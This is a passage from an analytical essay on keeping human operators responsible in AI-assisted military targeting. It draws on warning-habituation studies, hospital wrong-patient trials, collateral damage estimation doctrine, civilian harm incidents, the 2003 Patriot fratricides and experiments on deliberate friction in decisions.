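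At the start, the students rejected 87 per cent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76 per cent. A day or more without warnings restored some of the lost caution. The analysis covers the 102 students who took part for at least half of the days. Another 32 had dropped out, and they may have been less diligent, in which case the real decline would be steeper.

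At the end of the three weeks, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, even though many had installed the apps. An operator could likewise believe sincerely that civilians must not die and still click past the screen about them.

People are also less likely to notice a change in a message they see often. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, only 14 per cent noticed immediately. Designs that briefly blocked the click made an informed decision two to three times as likely. In a later study by the same group, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed a change to a third.

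### Confirming the right patient

Hospitals have tested confirmation steps on a large scale, and doctors have more at stake than students choosing apps. A doctor with several records open can easily order a drug for the wrong person. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other providers to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. The first group worked as usual. The second saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering anything.

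The researchers counted the times someone placed an order, quickly withdrew it and then placed it for a different patient. Earlier checks had confirmed that about three quarters of such events were real mistakes, but the count misses any mistake that nobody notices. The single click reduced the odds of an error by 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 28), while typing the details reduced them by 40 per cent (29 to 50).

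This result is more encouraging for confirmation steps than that of the phone experiment. The trial lasted about seven months, and the average provider went through more than 220 sessions, so repetition did not eliminate the benefit. The benefit may still have shrunk over time, since the figures for it are averages over the whole period.

Typing probably works better because a doctor cannot enter the patient's age without looking at it. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near-misses fell by 35 per cent in one emergency department during an eight-week project that introduced a similar step. NEJM Journal Watch reports on five New York emergency departments that made prescribers wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per thousand, but each error averted took an hour and a half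 of physician time. An air force would gladly spend that much time to avoid bombing the wrong house, provided the strike could be delayed by a few seconds.

A second person can do the checking instead, as in Arkin's two-key override. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes an Iranian hospital where a nurse verified and countersigned each electronic order a resident entered. A countersignature helps only if the second person examines the order, and busy people find ways around controls that slow them down. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (2026) reviews the evidence on a rule that let providers open only one patient's record at a time. A randomised trial and several weaker studies found no reduction in errors, and some providers had begun using a colleague's login to get their work done. A weapon crew may similarly learn a superior's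 code and use it themselves if he is hard to reach at night.

### How much of this applies to weapons

Operators might habituate to the advisor faster than the students did to their warnings. If a mission has ten obligations and an operator flies it every day, she will see more screens in eight days than the average student saw in three weeks, and hers will have the same text every time. But she is a trained professional who knows that people may die, and the hospital trial suggests that professionals keep paying some attention. However, an ordering error is usually a slip that the doctor would recognise at once, while an operator can look carefully at the right truck and still be wrong about who is in it.

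The larger difference is that the operator has nothing to check when she states "I accept responsibility for this mission", whereas people in both fields had a warning or a patient's details to check and could get it wrong. On Arkin's final screen she types her own name, which she can do without looking at anything. The hospital result suggests having her enter a fact about the current mission instead, such as the nearest protected building and its distance from the target area. She would then at least have to look at the map. These studies don't show whether she would also feel more responsible, because they counted errors and did not ask anyone how responsible they felt.

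A sceptic can therefore object that an operator may click to accept responsibility without reflecting on the decision. The students with unchanging warnings ended up accepting almost half of the apps they knew they should refuse, and each acceptance would have looked like an informed choice in a log. After a bad strike, the armed force could cite the operator's ticks and typed name as proof that she had weighed the rules, and she would be fully accountable even if she barely remembered making the decision.

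Defenders of confirmation steps can reply that this argument applies only to badly designed ones, and that better wording, rarity and required reasons would make people think. The evidence supports better wording and rarity up to a point. In Vance and colleagues' study, caution fell by 11 points when the warning's appearance changed and by 32 when it stayed the same. But half of their variations were animations, and a kill-zone warning that flips over on the screen is the sort of game-like feature that Cummings tells designers to avoid. Changing what the operator has to read or answer would be more suitable.

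Showing warnings and confirmations less often should also help. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, recommends concentrating on serious concerns and limiting redundant warnings, but notes that only longer field trials could show whether people keep paying attention. The advisor already shows only the prohibitions that have changed. It could do the same with obligations, and operators should very seldom need the override that forces an attack. An elaborate confirmation makes most sense for that override, because the operator faces a particular rule and a particular group of people, and has probably not seen the screen for months.

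Arkin's design does not ask the operator for a reason, even when she has decided to break a rule. She acknowledges each violation and ticks a box. Writing a sentence in her own words would take perhaps half a minute, and her superior could read it before turning the second key. Having to justify themselves helped the people in the simulated flights that Cummings describes, but they had not already decided to break a rule. An operator in a hurry could also type "military necessity" every time, and if her superior accepted that, giving a reason would become as routine as ticking the box.

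Hospitals have also found an improvement that requires no confirmation. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders, and wrong-patient errors were significantly less common when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. The photographs were not assigned at random, so patients who had one may have differed in other ways. Doctors could see whom they were treating without clicking on anything or spending extra time.

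## Showing the operator who is likely to be harmed

A patient's photograph reminds a doctor that the order on her screen is for a particular person. In March 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed a far more violent reminder for the US president. A young officer accompanied the president, carrying the nuclear launch codes in a case. Fisher suggested putting the codes in a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a butcher's knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands before launching the missiles.

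In *The Heart of Deterrence*, Wellerstein (2012) quotes Fisher, who imagined a president at a staff meeting approving a nuclear war plan by its number, in jargon that "holds what is involved at a distance". Fisher reasoned that if the president had to look at one innocent person and kill him, he would realise what death is before ordering tens of millions of deaths. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified and told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that he might never push the button.

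Fisher's friends assumed that the president's judgment in the staff meeting was undistorted. Fisher could reply that a president who can order millions of deaths only if he avoids imagining one of them has not understood his order. But the knife tests whether a president can bring himself to stab someone, which is a poor guide to whether a launch is justified. A gentle president might fail even when he had good reason to launch, while a brutal one would pass easily. An enemy who knew about the capsule might also doubt that the president would ever retaliate. Wellerstein thinks the story captures a tension in nuclear deterrence, which depends on both cold logic and deep emotion, though the two are hard to combine.

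The knife in Fisher's proposal gives the president no new information. He already knows that millions will die, and the volunteer would not otherwise have been one of them. Most displays proposed for weapon operators correct the operator's beliefs, for example by showing that someone has walked into the target area or that a building has a red cross on its roof. Other displays would follow Fisher and use faces, names or images of past harm to try to make her give more weight to deaths she already expects. A photograph can do both, since it may also show her that the person in the doorway is a child.

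### How analysts estimate the harm

US operators and commanders already receive some information about likely victims in the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains how analysts made these estimates at the time. Defense Daily reports that commands now use a later, classified version.

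The analyst first checks that someone has positively identified the target as a valid military one. She then draws a line around it at a set distance, called the collateral effects radius. At level 1 the radius is wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If no house, school or other civilian object lies inside the line, she rates the strike "low" and stops. If one does, she rates it "high" and goes on to the next level, where she assumes a more specific weapon or way of using it, which usually gives a smaller area.

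By level 4, a guided bomb has to explode below ground or inside the target building, so the earth or walls absorb its fragments. Each such restriction protects civilians but may expose the attacking force to more danger or make the strike less likely to succeed.

People can still be hurt when the rating is "low". At the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform has a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. At level 4, the limit is less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings, on the assumption that people indoors are hurt mainly when a building collapses on them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that debris thrown by the blast has proved a significant hazard in real operations, although nobody had worked out its effects.

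The analyst estimates the number of people only at level 5, if she has not been able to get civilian objects out of the danger area. A briefing by the Joint Staff, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), lists three factors, which amount to a simple product:

$$\text{casualties}=\text{affected area}\times\text{population density}\times\text{casualty factor}$$

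Suppose a bomb would affect 400 square metres of a restaurant. If the tables give an evening density of five people per 100 square metres and the casualty factor is 0.25, the estimate is five casualties. If the daytime density is one person per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to one. The densities come from assumptions about how people in that country usually spend their days and nights, not from a count of the diners, and the Joint Staff warns that casualty estimation "is not an exact science".

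The analyst then compares her estimate with a cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the estimate is higher, the rating is "5 High" and the decision goes up the chain of command. In 2009 it went as far as the president or the secretary of defense. If the cut-off is ten and she expects eight civilian casualties, the rating is "5 Low". A commander who looks only at the rating could approve the strike without thinking about the eight people. The word "Low" is an effective moral buffer, and replacing the rating with "8 civilians expected killed or injured" would take no extra time.

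Some people who want fewer civilian deaths defend the cut-off. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. She may be right about the planners who set the cut-off, but an officer whose estimate falls below it may think that someone else has already had that discussion.

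### What the number leaves out

The estimate excludes people whose presence the analyst cannot predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also assumes that the weapon works as designed and that nothing in the target explodes after the bomb does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not require a formal estimate for tank guns or for many of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target.

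Estimates also go out of date. An analyst with no image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the added risk, but a family can move into an empty house in an afternoon. When a target is about to escape, a controller on the ground or a member of the aircrew may give a quick estimate aloud. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

The estimate doesn't count the people being targeted either, unless the target also has a civilian use. The analyst assumes they were identified correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the man in the officer's pickup truck is actually a plumber, the operator will kill a civilian even if the panel correctly shows that nobody near him will be hurt.

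A precise figure can falsely reassure the operator. "Expected civilian harm: 0" may mean only that an analyst found no occupied buildings near the target in a picture taken last month. A less misleading panel would give the picture's date, a range instead of a single figure, and a reminder that the estimate excludes passers-by. The operator could read all this in a few seconds. To slow habituation, the panel should emphasise whatever is unusual about each strike.

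Checking past casualty estimates against what happened would help more. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, report that nobody calibrates the models with the results of real operations. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Calibration could also make commanders less cautious. According to one argument in Defense Daily, if the model overstates casualties for some kinds of strike, correcting it would free commanders to attack targets they now leave alone.

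### Two thousand incidents

Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US military. They draw on its studies of incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* counts over 2,000 incidents in these studies and sorts them into 12 pathways to harm.

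Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA found that in about half the cases, the forces had mistaken civilians for the enemy, rather than hurting civilians near a real enemy as they had assumed. More precise weapons do not protect people who have been misidentified in this way. Some of these civilians had behaved in a way that looked threatening. In other cases, a drone crew following the right vehicle had lost it and picked up another without noticing.

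Even when the target was genuine, commanders rarely expected the civilian harm that followed. The civilians were unseen inside a building, or they walked into the area just before the weapon landed. Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments before a strike, which makes it easier to miss someone approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch back to a wider view before deciding to fire, which takes a moment and needs no new software.

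Lewis and Ilachinski propose four uses of AI that would draw an operator's attention to such people:

- An alert when someone new enters the area around the target.
- A comparison between the images behind the damage estimate and the latest ones, to pick out changes such as extra cars beside a house.
- A warning that the vehicle on the screen may not be the one the crew was following earlier.
- Recognition of protective symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, which an operator can miss because she is concentrating on a threat or because an infrared camera makes colours hard to distinguish.

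Lewis and Ilachinski apply some of these ideas to a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. US forces believed they were attacking a suicide bomber on his way to the airport, but the driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. An alert about people entering the courtyard might have given the decision-makers more time to look, but it would not have identified the driver. For that, Lewis and Ilachinski suggest tracking signs of civilian life as carefully as signs of a threat. The car had reportedly stopped at the offices of his aid organisation that day, but the military only had a process for noting visits to suspected enemy locations, not visits that suggested the driver was a civilian.

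This imbalance may be common in targeting software. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted attack that it says uses only technology already in service. In the account, a system gives a man called Christo a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. An analyst has three minutes to review his posts, his contacts and his movements near a base. Almost everything she learns about him explains why he might be an enemy. Later, software classifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" because of their size and the way they walk. Detailed information about a person can thus make it easier to attack him, and a label can lead the operator to overlook that someone on her screen may be a civilian.

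### Whether the alerts would work

The incidents in Lewis and Ilachinski's study are good evidence that these alerts address real causes of death. They do not show how many deaths the alerts would prevent, and Lewis and Ilachinski call the study a first step. They mention that the Australian armed forces had already found symbol recognition useful in field experiments. Results may differ for a faded cross on a damaged roof, or where fighters paint crosses on their own buildings. Lewis and Ilachinski would use the software only to alert the operator or her superiors, who would decide whether the building is really protected.

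False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose civilians wander into the area in 5 of 100 planned strikes. The software detects all of them but also mistakes something else for a person in 20 of the other strikes. Only one alert in five is genuine, and operators who learn this may start to dismiss the alerts, as the students in Vance and colleagues' study did with warnings about apps. In a busy town, even accurate alerts could be useless because somebody is always walking past. Designers could limit alerts to people likely to be within the weapon's effects when it lands, but this would require a good estimate of how long the weapon takes to arrive.

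Software that fails to detect people may be more dangerous than software that raises false alarms. An operator who used to search the edges of the picture might stop once software does it for her, and take the absence of an alert as proof that the area is empty. Devitt warns that software will overlook protected objects if its engineers spend most of their time labelling military ones. A display could show how confident the software is and the evidence behind each alert, but Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cautions that dashboards meant to explain an AI's conclusions add complexity and can weaken human control. An operator with ten seconds left to decide needs to see the person at the edge of the frame more than she needs to know how the software found him.

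Alerts can also make operations more effective. Someone who fires at the wrong car has wasted a weapon and left the real target free. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to get a better view and saw that the diggers were children. Waiting took a little time and did not let a legitimate target escape. Lewis and Ilachinski also report that civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20 per cent within a year after commanders changed their guidance on air strikes, checkpoints and other operations in response to CNA's findings. This was a before-and-after comparison in a changing war, so other causes may have contributed. Still, it suggests that lessons from past incidents can save lives through changes in guidance, even without on-screen alerts.

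It's less clear whether the alerts would make an operator feel more responsible. They might, because she could no longer tell herself that she hadn't known about the people in the courtyard. Devitt argues that people are morally blameworthy only if they understood the situation, were able to act rightly and were free to decide. An alert that she has time to act on therefore makes her more responsible, and if she also feels more responsible, the feeling matches her actual responsibility. An alert that appears two seconds before impact comes too late for her to act on, and could leave her in a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm she couldn't prevent.

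### Faces and numbers

Arguments for also showing faces usually rely on the identified victim effect, the tendency to help one particular person more readily than a group described by statistics. In an experiment reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger and $1.43 for those who read both.

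Later research gives little reason to expect that a child's face on a targeting screen would make an operator care much more, so a casualty estimate beside it may have little effect to undo. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and people's responses, which explains about a quarter of one per cent of the variation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the original experiments with 1,004 people and found no effect. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the result might be different with real money.

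Researchers who study numbness to large numbers try to explain why more deaths do not produce proportionately more concern. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a ten-million-dollar grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to judge the lives saved as a share of those at risk. An officer might similarly think of three expected deaths as few because the campaign has already killed thousands, although those three people would lose just as much. Showing her the face of one person at risk would not necessarily help her appreciate the difference between three deaths and thirty.

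None of these participants had to decide whether to kill anyone. A donor who feels sorry for Rokia loses a dollar or two, whereas an operator who feels sorry for a man's daughter may let him escape and attack somebody else. To find out whether faces improve targeting decisions, researchers could tell every operator in a simulation that two children are in the house, but show only half the operators photographs of the children. If the photographs increased refusals of justified and unjustified strikes equally, they would have made operators more reluctant to fire but no better at judging when to fire.

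### Who appears in the picture

Showing the operator faces also favours the people whom a camera can see. A drone may film a boy beside the truck, but it cannot film the passengers on the bus that the truck's driver will bomb next week, or the patients who will suffer if a strike cuts off a hospital's electricity. A mid-1980s proposal by the physicist Owen Chamberlain raises the same problem. Wellerstein recounts that Chamberlain wanted the 200 most important political and military leaders in each superpower to send a relative to live in the other. A Soviet general with a granddaughter in Boston would have had a strong reason to spare Boston, but less reason to spare a city where none of the relatives lived.

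The armed force would also choose which pictures to show. It could show an operator the children in the house or the victims of the target's last bombing. Both groups are real people whose deaths matter, but pictures of the bombing victims would probably make her more willing to fire. A rule that required pictures of everyone affected would be fairer, but nobody can photograph the target's future victims, and an operator with a minute to decide could not look at every picture.

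An interface can show operators the faces of civilians only if the military knows they are there and recognises them as civilians. In most of CNA's cases, the attackers either thought no civilians were present or mistook them for the enemy. Before the Kabul strike, a display designed to arouse sympathy could not have identified the target as an aid worker, because the operators believed he was a bomber.

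Devitt cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents, harm that rules and procedures repeatedly produce, and deaths that commanders foresee and accept as militarily necessary. Alerts could prevent some accidents. Showing faces could matter most for the deaths that commanders accept, because in those cases the officer knows that she will probably kill the family next door and has to decide whether the target is worth it. Neither measure would do much about a cut-off that is too high or a procedure that gives her forty seconds, since she doesn't control them.

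Fisher's friends reasonably worried that emotion would distort judgment, but it can also improve an officer's decision about whether to accept civilian deaths. An officer who feels nothing about the family may not ask whether the strike could wait until they leave for school. Distress may make her look harder for an alternative, or she may fix her attention on the children and miss a second group of civilians behind the house. Repeated exposure could also numb her or harm her psychologically, which is a reason to limit how much disturbing material each person sees. Armed forces could avoid some of these risks by showing faces and past cases in training, when nobody is waiting for a decision. During a strike, a plain line such as "five people live next door, two of them children" would take two seconds to read and give the officer a reason to look for an alternative.

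## Deliberate delay and effort in time-critical targeting

An operator can read such a line in two seconds, but some designers want her to take longer over the decision. They build in deliberate friction, a delay or effort meant to make the user think before acting. The obvious objection is that targets move, and a force must strike a time-critical target, such as the Tomahawk controller's missile launcher, within a short period or lose the chance. Armed forces have worked hard to remove delays from these decisions.

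How much deliberate delay and effort hinder an operation depends on how much time there is to engage the target and how many people can share the work. The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little time and little outside help. The US campaign against Iran in 2026 reportedly reached a thousand strikes in a day, but much of the pressure there may have come from the number of targets rather than the time available for each.

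### The Patriot crews of 2003

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that it was coming straight at them. The crew checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send automatically but received none, probably because the Tornado's transmitter had lost power without the airmen knowing.

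Cummings's figure of ten seconds for a veto comes from a US Army document. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, puts the time at about one minute. In automatic mode a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so ten seconds could be the time allowed for a veto, and one minute could be the time from the first alarm. For the Tornado, one minute is the better figure because it comes from an inquiry into that engagement.

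The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A pause would probably have saved the aircraft by giving the crew better evidence, even without a stronger sense of responsibility. But if the symbol had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

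Extra time helps most when operators have something to check and know that they should check it. The crew had little reason to use their minute to question the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's study of the human errors behind the Patriot shootdowns. His paper *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had already shown that the computer could misclassify aircraft, but nobody included this in the operators' training. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that might have identified the Tornado.

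The crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, but those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriots. A computer that almost always identifies aircraft correctly can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms if nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

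The second mistake happened after commanders had added a pause. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that they wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered the launchers back to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

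This pause failed because the step that ended it also fired the weapon. A safer design would require a separate order to fire after the pause ended. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, and it looks like a case of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the officer either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do.

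The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can hit before permission is given, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily for the coalition, no more missiles came, so it never found out how much harm the delay would have done.

### A thousand strikes a day

The usual figure for the 2026 campaign is a thousand strikes in 24 hours. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls this number "widely cited", without giving a source, and calculates that it leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led US Central Command. Kurilla said the command had built a system that let it "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that his successor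 was using it against Iran. He was describing capacity, so his remark does not confirm that US forces struck a thousand targets on any particular day.

The division is correct, since a day has 86,400 seconds, but it assumes that one reviewer handles every strike in turn. If *n* teams work in parallel on *N* strikes a day, each team has

$$t=\frac{86{,}400\,n}{N}$$

seconds per strike. With 20 teams and a thousand strikes, that comes to 1,728 seconds, or about 29 minutes. Adding a three-minute pause to every strike would take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of reviewing time a day. Seven more people on eight-hour shifts could cover it if one person did the extra thinking for each strike. For a force that can hit a thousand targets in a day, this is a small expense.

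Teams would have less time than the average when many targets came up at once. If 200 of the thousand targets came up in a single hour, the 20 teams would have six minutes for each. And if one commander had to approve every strike personally, he would again average only 86 seconds for each, however many teams worked below him. The extra teams help only if they can make decisions themselves. Giving each team its own strikes also fits better with Cummings's advice to involve as few people as possible in a decision. That advice draws on research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, so 20 people who all sign the same strike might each assume that the others had checked it.

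Pausing before a strike loses a target only if the target would escape or fire during the pause. Suppose 950 of the thousand targets are buildings and 50 are mobile launchers, ten of which would drive away or fire during an extra three minutes. Pausing before every strike would lose those ten launchers, and perhaps the lives of the people they fire at. Exempting all 50 launchers would avoid that loss and still leave 47.5 hours of extra review for the buildings, so the need to strike launchers quickly does not justify rushing decisions about the buildings.

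The same arithmetic applies to Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026) calls the case politically contested and does not base its argument on it.

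If the report is accurate, a thousand reviews took five and a half hours of work. At three minutes each, they would have taken 50 hours. Six people could do the extra work in about a day, so a shortage of reviewers is a poor explanation for such short reviews.

### Ways to slow a decision

The simplest kind of friction is a timed pause. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from an American advocacy group, would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences against incoming projectiles. The five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the road, and more than about seven seconds helped them little.

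A thousand five-second pauses would add only 83 minutes a day, but they may achieve little. ARI uses the Tornado as an example and puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. By the British inquiry's figure, however, the crew had twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. ARI also describes a hypothetical naval officer who sees a 94 per cent confidence score and has no time to ask what the other six per cent contains, but five seconds would not be long enough to find out. An operator could also spend the pause waiting for the button to light up, as many people do with a countdown on a website.

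A more demanding measure is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the software's output. The officer watching the pickup truck would look at the video, write down whether she thinks the driver is the wanted commander, and only then see the software's output. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes a milder version in which the analyst sees the recommendation at once but not the confidence score. This saves time, though the recommendation alone may sway the analyst.

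The recorded judgement also lets a commander compare the operator's first and final answers. In *Per Aspera ad Astra, or Flourishing via Friction*, Natali (2023) proposes measuring a system's influence on its users by how often they change their answers. If an operator abandons her own answer every time the software disagrees, she adds almost nothing to the decision, even if she spends half an hour on it.

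Talbert would require the person who authorises a strike to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and would hold the strike if she cannot. But she could copy a reason such as "matches the commander's truck and is heading for the town" from the panel beside the video. Requiring her to give the best reason not to strike would make her look for what the panel leaves out. She might write "nobody has seen the driver's face", and would then know what to check.

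Software could supply the counter-argument as well. In what Natali calls a "judicial protocol", AI systems defend conflicting answers and a person decides between them. The user sees both sides but, Natali admits, may simply follow the more persuasive one. Other designs show several answers with a confidence score for each, decline to answer hard cases, or present the most similar past cases and leave the conclusion to the user.

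No force could take all these steps for every shot, so Talbert would require more of them as the risk rises. Missile defence would have few or none, while deliberate strikes that could widen a war would have the most, including having different people find the target and authorise the attack. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as accepting it, because requiring one click to approve and five to challenge makes more work for careful operators.

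Grading has its own weakness, because a commander in a hurry can call almost any target urgent. An armed force could discourage this by checking how often each unit claims the exemption and how many of those targets would have escaped.

### What the experiments found

Researchers call designs that make people think before they accept a computer's answer "cognitive forcing". In the best-known experiment, in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked about 200 people to choose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait for the advice, some had to decide first, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed bad advice less often than people who simply received advice with an explanation.

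But the designs gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their overreliance the most. An armed force that chose its interface by asking operators which they preferred could easily pick the one that makes them least careful.

Results from professionals are less encouraging. Natali describes a study in which radiologists judged an image first, and an AI then showed them the three most similar cases from its records. Their accuracy improved by about 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The radiologists still rated the support as useful, especially those with less experience. People's ratings may therefore be a poor guide to whether friction works. The comparison with the people choosing ingredients is only suggestive, because the radiologists received a different kind of support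 and their results were early.

By 2025 most tests of frictional AI had still involved one person using one AI system in a controlled setting. La Rosa and Beretta review this work in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* and doubt that the results carry over to organisations in which many people and systems share a decision. They also warn that measures such as forced waiting may be useless or even counterproductive when time is critical, and that too much friction leads to frustration and habituation. These methods therefore look weakest in a targeting cell, where decisions are shared, time is short and the work is constantly repeated.

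La Rosa and Beretta suggest continually refining friction based on users' performance and feedback. A targeting cell could do this by planting known mistakes in training sessions and keeping only the steps that help operators catch them.

Like the hospital trials, these experiments do not establish whether friction makes people feel more responsible. An operator who decides before seeing the software's answer may feel that the decision is hers because she remembers reaching it alone. Or she may feel relieved when the software's answer matches hers, and feel less responsible as a result. Ratings of responsibility taken before and after she sees the answer could show which happens.

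### When waiting costs lives

The Patriot's record in 2003 also supports the case for speed. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none of the missiles killed anyone in the coalition forces or did them any damage. The interceptions were too complex and too fast for any crew to manage by hand.

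Hawley severely criticises the Army for trusting the Patriot too much, but he still thinks defending against many missiles at once requires a high level of automation. People who tried to control each shot would be overwhelmed, and operators who distrust a good system can do harm by holding it back. Some vehicles carry defences that destroy an incoming anti-tank rocket within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to think. Talbert and ARI both accept such exceptions.

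Long quiet periods make last-second human control even less realistic. The general who asked for the Army's study described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have been watching an uneventful screen must first work out what is going on, and a short pause may end before they do. Hawley thinks crews also need to put in effort before the alarm, through longer training on difficult and unfamiliar cases, so that they know when to doubt the system.

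Defenders of speed can extend their argument to attacks. If a launcher is about to fire at a town, destroying it now may save far more people than a careful review would. Suppose another three minutes of checking would prevent one mistaken strike in every 50 strikes, each of which would kill five civilians, but would also let one launcher in 20 fire a missile that kills ten people. Over a hundred strikes, waiting would prevent ten deaths but allow 50 others. If the targets were warehouses, waiting would prevent the same ten deaths without allowing any others.

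Both figures are hard to know in a real war. Nobody can observe the attack that a successful strike prevented, which makes it easy to exaggerate the danger of waiting. The mistaken strike in Kabul seemed urgent because US forces believed they were preventing an attack.

Sometimes the operator knows who the target is, and the difficulty is deciding whether to kill him. The commentary in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case in which an enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. He is responsible for scores of coalition deaths, but he is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. The strike would be lawful and would almost certainly end the talks. There is little time to decide because he is preparing to leave for an unknown destination.

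Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike him, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Three minutes is hardly enough time to weigh a ceasefire against a dangerous man's escape. But his superiors and their advisers had known about the talks for months, and they could have agreed in advance what to do if he moved. Such planning takes effort, but it is done beforehand and so doesn't delay the decision to strike.

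### Options that never reach the screen

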